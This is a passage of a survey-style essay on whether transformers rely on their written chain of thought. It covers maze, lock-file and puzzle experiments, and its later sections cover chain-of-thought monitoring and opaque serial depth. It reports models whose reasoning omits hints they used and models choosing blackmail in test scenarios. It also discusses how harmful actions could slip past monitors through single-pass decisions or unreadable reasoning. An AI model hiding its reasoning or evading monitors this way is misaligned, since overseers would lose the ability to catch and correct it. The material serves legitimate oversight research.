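| without loops | without loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| without loops | caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| random walls | random walls | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| random walls | caves | not reported | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they usually did at least as well as the other models. Fine-tuning an existing eight-billion-parameter model gave largely similar results.

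The shuffled traces probably work like filler, since in training their tokens carry no information about the current maze. This is consistent with the theorems, which don't rule out solving a 900-cell maze without a meaningful trace. The path is also a chain of steps, since the model writes it one move at a time. The experiment shows that better accuracy after training on traces is not evidence that a model uses their content.

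Even the models trained on correct traces followed the algorithm loosely. The model trained on mazes with random walls produced valid traces for 81.1% of the mazes of that type that it solved. Reinforcement learning on the answers then raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces among its correct solutions fell to 43.4%. However, a single illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid, so an invalid trace can still contain many correct results.

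### Later passes reading the text

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They compared these effects with the effects of replacing the sentence and letting the model continue. The correlation between the two measures was weak but consistent. It was positive in 19 of the 20 chains and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

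Some attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, with very little attention to calculations. Switching these heads off reduced accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen ones. Their pattern seems to differ from the constructions, which read intermediate results, but the researchers' measure would miss much of that reading. It identified the heads using only sentences at least four apart, and a calculation often uses the result just before it.

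Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, designed a task in which the correct state is always known. A model manages three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. An episode lasts up to eight turns, with one command per turn. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file it switched, but not whether it is now locked. The prompt always contains the full history of events, so the model can work out whether each file is locked from the starting values and later changes.

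The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that hit a locked one. Qwen3-8B's rate was 22.8% when the model answered directly and 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. The ranges cover three versions of the experiment, which kept all, some or none of the reasoning from earlier turns.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by varying the text immediately before the command in 400 saved prompts for each model.

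| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| the model's reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| an accurate table of locks and locations | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| the model's own reasoning for this prompt | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

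The dots gave the model just as many extra positions but didn't help. The benefit therefore depends on the text's content, so the model must be reading it in later passes.

The result for the accurate table is harder to reconcile with the constructions, in which a pass needs only the current state and the next input. When given the table, Qwen3-8B attempted more than twice as many moves, often on files that the table listed as locked. The model's own reasoning must therefore supply something besides the state, probably a conclusion about which command the rules allow.

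The experiment shows that these models rely on their written reasoning, but not that they need it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 violations on log files, and 106 of them involved files whose last stated value was "locked" and whose lock hadn't changed since. So most of its mistakes weren't failures to track a changing state. In theory, the task doesn't need written steps either, because each lock can only be set or switched, and a log-precision transformer can track that in a single pass.

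Models can act on earlier written steps that are out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 histories for each model in which an earlier reply correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then announced a switch that locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the prompt included its earlier replies and in 10 when they were removed. The model therefore used its earlier replies, but unlike the automaton construction, it often failed to combine them with the later event.

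Fresh reasoning reduced the errors only from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had switched earlier in the episode, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements cut the errors from 26 to 13, which supports this explanation. The penalties in the Turing machine construction prevent the same kind of confusion.

When Qwen3-8B reasoned at every turn, deleting all its earlier reasoning raised the violation rate by only about half a percentage point, which could be chance. The model seems to have worked out the state of the locks from the history each time, rather than updating the last state it had written. In episodes of sixteen turns, keeping all the earlier reasoning helped more, lowering the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

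### Changing the text and watching the answer

Mouseli and Moayedi also made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. They let the model reason about each version, then swapped the reasoning between the two. With the reasoning it wrote for each version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file, and it moved the unlocked one in 45 of 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the file was locked in the prompt's history. The same swap raised the number of pairs in which Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file from 0 to 41 of 104. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

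The effect persisted in Qwen3-8B when the file's lock switched once before the decision. The model moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, but this model rarely moved the file after reasoning even when the file was unlocked, so the swap had little to change.

As in the constructions, the model's action in these tests depends on the written steps, but it doesn't depend on a single token. Editing only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked changed the action in just one pair. The rest of the reasoning still contained a plan based on the old value, and the model apparently followed that plan.

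Earlier experiments had found weaker effects. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted errors, and models could still reach the correct answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why such experiments can underestimate how much a model relies on its text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the chain. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

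Deleting a sentence can also mislead, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the chain. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

Resampling can also miss essential calculations, because it detects only the points where a chain could have gone differently. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations with a given sentence and 100 without it, and compared the final answers. Plans and changes of direction had larger effects than calculations. But in the cups construction, earlier text fully determines each token, so resampling c3 would always give c3 again. By this measure the token would have no importance, although the answer depends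 on it.

A model's answer may also be set before it starts writing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They used linear probes to predict each final answer from the model's internal vector just before the reasoning began. They scored the probes by the probability that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

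| Task | Probe score, range over five models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms in historical statements | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Plausible statements about sport | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points |

Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' internal vectors towards the opposite answer during the reasoning. This often reversed the answer, and the models sometimes wrote false claims to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. However, the push continued while the models wrote the final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

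These results don't contradict the theorems if the models can answer the questions in a single forward pass, and they probably can for most of them. Cox and colleagues add that the probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, which suggests that the models work out those answers as they write. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly, because reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did much better. Also, the model that gained most from reasoning on logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B, had the most predictable answers on that task.

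A model can still use its written reasoning after it has an early answer. When Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that implied the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, the task where the probes were nearly perfect. They also tested one model trained specifically to reason. The probes had some success on it, but shifting its vectors rarely changed the answer.

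Written reasoning can leave out a factor that influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models sometimes based their answers on superficial cues in the prompt, then wrote justifications that didn't mention them. Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). As Anthropic explains, they added a hint to each question, sometimes a wrong one, and checked whether models that used the hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, the rates fell to 20% and 29% on potentially harmful prompts and were also lower on harder questions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models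 still mention such cues much more often than other models.

Chen's team acknowledges that the models didn't need written reasoning for these tasks. A chain can also affect the answer without revealing everything that affected the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

Macar and colleagues tested whether a hint influences a model's answer through the text of its reasoning. They picked 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain that reached this answer without mentioning the hint and copied its opening sentences into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually with no sudden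 jump. The last sentences of such a chain nearly reveal the answer, so the earlier, gradual rise is more informative. It shows that the hint had altered many small steps and that later passes relied on them. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

### Chain length and problem size

Reasoning models often write more on harder problems, as GPT-5.2 did on majority and reachability. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two open-weight OpenAI models used more tokens on harder arithmetic problems. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, the larger model used significantly more tokens when a problem written in digits involved a carry. People also take longer on problems that involve a carry.

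The link between length and difficulty may hold only for familiar problems. Valmeekam and colleagues took a model trained on mazes without loops and compared the length of its traces with the number of operations that A* needed. The rank correlation was 0.98 on new mazes of the same type and 0.02 on mazes with random walls. Across all the mazes, the models often reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a path.

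*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models wrote less on the hardest problems. The study tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size where accuracy fell to zero, even though most were far below their token limits. The drop was clearest in o3-mini.

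Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the puzzles tested the models' willingness to write out long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disk solution but not a much longer one. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, rather than a list of moves, several models did well in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that River Crossing, another of the puzzles, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with the three-person boat that Shojaee and colleagues used. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism.

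Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and their main result still held. The models mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and began to fail at Hanoi with seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could reach their token limits. Lawsen himself notes that the failures start well below those limits, and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no model reached.

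Both sides can be right about the Tower of Hanoi, because writing a program tests whether a model knows the algorithm, while listing the moves tests whether it can carry the algorithm out. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The theoretical constructions would carry it out without errors at any size.

The drop in thinking tokens is weaker evidence about the theorems than the illegal moves are. A lower bound on steps applies only to a network that solves the problem, so a model that is going to fail can stop at any point without contradicting the bound. The moves in a Hanoi solution are also a chain of steps, since a short rule gives each move from the current position of the disks. In principle, a model could start listing moves with hardly any thinking beforehand.

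The models in the original study are now old, but some newer ones also write less when they fail on harder problems. Besides the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts at mathematics problems shrank from 79,100 tokens at the easiest level to 54,800 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 31,300 to 19,900. But over all attempts, including successful ones, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 used slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest. The models that wrote less also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens, so they may have been giving up on each approach sooner.

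Making models write more doesn't necessarily help. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) had models solve spatial puzzles one move at a time, which increased their reasoning tokens up to fivefold, or tenfold if they could undo moves. They wrote more on harder puzzles, but their paths didn't follow the rules any better.

Small errors also add up over a long chain. Lawsen calculates that a model that is 99.99% accurate on each token and can't correct its mistakes would get a 10,000-token answer entirely right less than 37% of the time. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. It makes a similar point about Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the length of the shortest solution.

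*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured this decline in twelve models. Each puzzle gave a starting arrangement, a target and a set of allowed operations, and the model had to find a sequence of operations from the start to the target. Accuracy fell below 50% when the shortest solution took between 19 and 31 operations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 operations and 34% of those that needed 30. If each operation had stayed as reliable as it was in the 10-operation puzzles, GPT-4o would have solved about 47% of the 30-operation puzzles, so its error rate per operation must have risen. The models solved 76% to 94% of the permutation puzzles with external tools and 17% to 42% by reasoning alone.

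Training on the shortest solutions improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the architecture imposes a limit. The failures alone don't show this, because the puzzles require the model to search for a solution as well as track the arrangement, and either could have gone wrong. Under the assumptions of saturated attention and log precision, a fixed-size transformer can track such an arrangement through a sequence of any length, so a limit on tracking would have to come from training or from something these assumptions leave out.

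## What the theorems imply about reading a model's reasoning

AI developers read their models' chains of thought, or have a second model read them, to catch signs that a model is about to do something harmful. The theorems suggest this might work because, if a model can't solve hard problems without writing, it also can't plan anything difficult that way.

sevdeawesome (2024), in *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew this conclusion from Merrill and Sabharwal's first paper. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, used the same idea to argue for monitoring. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

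1. One forward pass can carry out only a limited chain of dependent operations.
2. Some tasks need a longer chain.
3. A model that solves such a task must pass intermediate results through its written tokens.
4. A reader can understand those results.
5. The behaviour that overseers want to catch depends on such a task.

Complexity theory supports the first three steps, with qualifications. The last two need other evidence.

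### What the written tokens must carry

The first step follows from a standard transformer's fixed number of layers, since only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Looped transformers and continuous thoughts can pass results back without a written token, so the argument doesn't cover them.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word between losses. Anything the person will need later has to go on the board. A real model also stores keys and values from earlier passes, but the network could recompute them from the text.

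The third step holds in a fairly strong form for any task outside TC0. Suppose a constant-depth threshold circuit could compute the model's whole chain of thought from the question. One more forward pass would turn the chain into the answer, still at constant depth, so the task would be in TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer that always solves the cups problem must therefore write something that no such circuit can compute from the moves. A chain that contains only dots or only repeats the question doesn't meet this condition.

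So the text must carry information that the answer depends on. But this result applies to the chain as a whole. It doesn't identify which tokens matter, and the model may write any amount of other text around them.

### Which tasks are too long for one pass

The second step is much weaker for deployed models than for the transformers in the theorems, because the bounds concern inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a 32-layer transformer can decide whether two vertices are connected in a graph with up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, the limit is 2.1 billion vertices, far more than any prompt could list. These figures come from constructions, so they don't show that a trained model can do the same. However, in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on hard regular languages, the depth networks needed to train successfully closely matched the theory.

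The bounds are also worst-case, so a network that can't solve every instance of a problem in one pass may still solve nearly all of them.

The shuffling problem is an exception, because its typical cases are as hard as its worst ones. Any sequence of shuffles can be scrambled by adding a random shuffle to the end of each one and undoing it at the start of the next. Every shuffle in the new sequence is equally likely to be any of the 120, and the final arrangement differs from the original one only by the last random shuffle, which is known and can be undone. A network that was right on most random sequences could therefore solve any sequence, by scrambling it several times and taking the most common result. The scrambling takes only constant depth, so a single pass that did well on typical cases would be almost as surprising as TC0 = NC1. Nobody has a comparable argument for planning a project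 or finding a fault in a program.

A theorem can't establish that a particular model had to write out its reasoning on a particular prompt. Establishing that requires measuring what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

### Whether a reader can understand the tokens

The constructions don't require readable text. The cups transformer writes c1 to c5, but five unrelated words would work as well if the network's transition table used them consistently. A reader who took those words in their ordinary sense would learn nothing about the ball.

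Korbak and colleagues base the fourth step on training instead. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so it tends to use words roughly as people do. They combine this with the theorems to argue that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand it. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The claim that people can understand the chain of thought is an observation about current models, and later training could make it false. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards any text that helps the model reach them, whether or not people can read it, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier models that drifted away from legible English under this kind of training.

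Levy and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that written tokens store the state of a computation but don't explain how that state was produced. Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that computes 42 step by step does use the others, but the list doesn't contain the rule for computing them. A program that worked out two numbers at a time could also write down only every second one, leaving even the list of results incomplete.

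In monitoring, though, a reader usually wants to know something narrower than the whole algorithm, such as whether the model plans to delete a file. A list of intermediate results can show this even if it omits how the model reached them. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete and recommend monitoring them only as one of several layers of protection. The objection about meaning is harder to answer. The maze experiments with shuffled traces showed that models can be more accurate after learning to write text that has nothing to do with the problem, so a model's correct answers don't show that a reader has understood its chain of thought.

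### Harm that takes little computation

Korbak and colleagues leave it open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to another computer. But a model that approves payments can approve a fraudulent one with a single token. As people hand more high-stakes decisions to AI systems, more of the harmful actions those systems can take will be this simple.

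The same problem arises inside long tasks. An agent writing a large program may have to write out most of its work, but it could decide in a single forward pass to leave a known bug unfixed. The third step guarantees only that the hard part of the computation passes through the tokens. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the visible reasoning on a hard task could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

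According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a developer who relies on monitoring must separately show that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

### Measuring the computation between readable tokens

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a number for each architecture instead of a growth rate. The number is the architecture's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a system can carry out without passing through something readable.

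The definition of opaque serial depth treats the whole system as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token it writes. Each gate combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. An analyst marks certain points as readable, usually the input and output tokens. The depth of a readable point is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it from other readable points, and the opaque serial depth is the largest of these values. These circuits may grow only polynomially in size with the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any computation.

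Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute upper bounds from the network's own operations. Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *n* levels, rounded up. For a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the count is as follows:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which takes 2 levels.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
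- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Maximum length in tokens | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,000 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 |

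The bound hardly depends on text length. For the smallest model, it is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds 8.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes such bounds in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth. But part of the difference arises because their example had only 28 layers, while Gemma has 48.

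Other designs change the figure far more. In this table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors, and T is the length of the text. Constant factors are left out.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent blocks in place of attention | (L + T)·log D |
| k continuous thoughts, if unreadable | k·L(log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

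The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. The bound is 608,016 if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable and 23,571 if they count as readable, which are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound for the corresponding standard Gemma 4 model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people or other models can answer questions about the computation from the text, and the other is to look at what training rewarded. They also describe paraphrasing the reasoning to see whether the model still does as well. If its accuracy drops, it may have relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although unfamiliar phrasing can also cause a drop.

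An upper bound is the right kind of figure for oversight because it limits how much a model could compute without writing it down. But these bounds still allow a lot of computation. The standard hard problem for a single pass is combining a long sequence of shuffles of five objects. Combining two shuffles takes one multiplication and a sum of 120 terms, for a depth of 8. With the doubling method, combining a million takes 20 rounds and a total depth of 160. The bound for the smallest Gemma model is 4,490, so it doesn't imply that the model must write anything to solve the problem, even at that length. P-complete planning problems are better candidates for tasks that need more depth, but nobody has proved that they need it.

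### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) try to remove most of the judgement from the definition. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from material humans can understand, training has added no new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data. The reserved tokens that Ramji and colleagues trained models to use would fail this test.

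For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, their depth is roughly

L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 entries and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

A developer can calculate this figure before training, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. But that also means the figure stays the same if the model's reasoning turns into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose to accept this limitation, and they recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of whether a monitor can follow the text.

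### Reasoning that models have to write, and reasoning they happen to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that write out their reasoning because they can't do the task otherwise (necessity) and models that tend to write it out even though they could manage without it (propensity). They consider monitoring most dependable when the writing is necessary. When it isn't, a harmless-looking chain is weak evidence of safety, since the model could have done the relevant reasoning in its activations. Monitoring can still be useful in such cases. The models that Mouseli and Moayedi tested acted on their written reasoning in a task that a single pass can, in theory, handle.

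Some evidence supports the emphasis on whether a task requires written reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests by Emmons and others, who chose tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. The models struggled to do these tasks while hiding what a monitor was meant to detect. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise describes current models as typically monitorable when written reasoning is necessary, but warns that this may not last.

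Chain-of-thought monitoring has already become less effective for one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second model answered questions about what Astra had done. When the second model saw only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes this mainly to shorter, less informative chains, and thinks Astra both needs to write out its reasoning less and is less inclined to. The gap narrowed as the chains grew longer, which is what we would expect if models have to write out long computations. But longer chains also give the second model more text to work with, so the tests don't show which of the two narrowed the gap.

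In two of the tests, the gap remained even with long chains. A change to the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change. Being influenced by a prompt takes little serial computation, so the influence need not appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required, and infers that the risk of evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

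Depth alone doesn't explain the decline. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, and that this may have contributed. But a model can learn to do more with the same number of layers, and measuring its architecture would not reveal this.

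Developers may be able to influence propensity. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically for monitorability made their reasoning more informative to a monitor, though it is uncertain whether the gains survive further training. The necessity of written steps shrinks as models get better at working without them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore proposes that companies report information about their models' architecture and how much the models can do without a chain of thought, compared with what they can do overall.
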